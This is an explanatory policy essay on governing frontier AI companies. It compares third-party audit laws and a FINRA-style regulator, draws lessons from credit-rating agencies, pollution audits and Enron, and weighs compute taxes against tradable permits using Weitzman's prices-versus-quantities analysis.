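| Scheme | What the auditor may see | Who pays | What happens after a failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | All materials reasonably needed, unredacted | The developer, whatever the result | The developer publishes a redacted report; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for a repeat |
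| California SB 813 | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer may pay market rates, whatever the result | Nothing automatic, but a court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | No new right of access; the auditor must report gaps | Normally the audited company | The company receives suggested fixes; the law's penalties apply only to auditors who break its rules |
| FINRA-style body (proposal) | New models before release, with details unsettled | The industry | Presumably the company can't sell the model until it passes |

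Only the FINRA-style body clearly could block a dangerous model before it reached the public, and it would also have the greatest power to delay harmless ones. It would probably need a statute, partly because it would face the same antitrust problem as an agreement to slow down, as Le360 explains. FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC has to approve them.

The Constitution may limit how a private regulator can punish a company. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review. A private AI regulator with the power to block a model might face the same objection. The law professor Kevin Frazier examines the wider constitutional question in a paper whose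 abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the dangers of advanced models, which is the main reason to involve private experts.

### When companies pay their own auditors

The record of credit-rating agencies is a warning for all these schemes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid agencies such as Moody's to rate the bundles, and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this failure, but the agencies also had a financial reason not to examine the securities too closely.

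The Illinois act and SB 813 both forbid payments that depend on the result of an audit. That rules out a bonus for a good report, but it doesn't stop a developer from replacing its auditor the following year. The threat of replacement would be serious because the Illinois act may apply to only about a dozen companies. An auditor with three clients paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if one of them left.

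An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 industrial plants that had to pay for pollution audits. Normally, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the plants eligible for audits, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

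A state could copy this system by collecting the audit fee from each developer and choosing the auditor itself. This would cost developers little more than Illinois' system does, but they could no longer choose who sees their secrets. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy. An inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and it may be impossible to prove either of them wrong.

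Financial auditing is a more mixed precedent. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning slightly more from advising it than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such consulting and created a public board to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the reform left that conflict of interest in place and relied on supervision. AB 1405 takes a similar approach, but while it lets the agency investigate complaints, it does not require regular inspections.

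FINRA's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that a bill in Congress would move FINRA's powers to the SEC, and that the conservative Heritage Foundation calls FINRA ineffective and opaque. But one technology executive who favours abolition told the publication that the SEC has fewer rules, so industry funding doesn't always produce a lenient regulator. The article also says that FINRA carries out thousands of examinations a year, paid for largely by industry fees, and that the SEC may not have the staff to replace it.

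For AI, companies' influence over the rules may be a bigger problem than lenience. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few companies writing the rules for everyone. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) likewise warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents, and would give self-regulatory bodies a limited role under public oversight. That seems right, because a private body can supply engineers and tests, but only a government can be accountable to the people who bear the risk and have no seat on the body's board.

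### Taxes and permits on compute

A government could also charge companies for risk in advance by taxing the compute they use to train frontier models. The tax would fix the price, but the amount of compute companies would use would remain uncertain. To fix the amount, the government could instead issue a set number of permits and let companies trade them, though the price of a permit would then be uncertain. Under either system, companies decide for themselves which training runs are worth the price.

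Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which is better when the government doesn't know how much companies value what it wants to limit. Applied to compute, his result for straight-line curves is

average advantage of a tax over a cap = *σ*² × (*c* − *d*) / (2*c*²)

where *c* is how quickly the value of another unit of compute falls as companies use more, *d* is how quickly the damage from another unit rises, and *σ*² (the variance) measures the government's uncertainty about companies' valuations. The tax is better if *c* is larger than *d*, and the cap is better if *d* is larger.

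Suppose the government expects another unit of compute to be worth $200 million minus $1 million for every unit already in use, but could be wrong by $20 million either way. At 100 units, one more unit would cause $100 million in expected damage. The government can cap compute at 100 units or charge $100 million a unit.

| Rise in damage per unit for each extra unit | Units used with the tax | Units used with the cap | Better policy, on average |
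|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 million | 80 or 120 | 100 | Tax, by $150 million |
| $4 million | 80 or 120 | 100 | Cap, by $600 million |

If danger rises slowly, the tax is better because companies can train more when the benefits turn out to be high. If danger rises steeply, those 20 extra units do far more harm than good. A hard cap therefore suits a technology that becomes much more dangerous beyond a certain point. Many people who fear frontier AI think it has such a point, but they don't know where it is, and a cap in the wrong place could allow great harm or block useful models. A monthly risk ceiling would limit danger directly instead of compute, but officials would have to measure the danger.

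Tradable permits work well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whichever factory emits it. But ten AI training runs of 10^26 operations may be much less dangerous than a single run of 10^27, which uses the same total compute. A company could buy enough permits for the large run without breaking the overall cap, so a safety rule would also have to limit the size of each run.

Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits for AI to cut emissions and help academics and smaller companies, who could profit from using less compute. For catastrophic risk, the same incentive could backfire, because methods that need less compute also make dangerous abilities cheaper to produce. If the government gave out free permits based on past use, as is common in carbon markets, it would also favour the companies that already train the largest models.

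A tax on all compute would be poorly targeted too. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 operations a year to answer users' questions, roughly as many as a leading company needs to train a new model. The tax would therefore charge about as much for a year of ordinary use as for creating a more dangerous system.

The government could also require a deposit that a company would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. A deposit of $1 billion would cover only 0.02% of a $5 trillion catastrophe. But if the company also lost it after a near miss, the deposit would work much like Weil's punitive damages, and the government would already hold the money.
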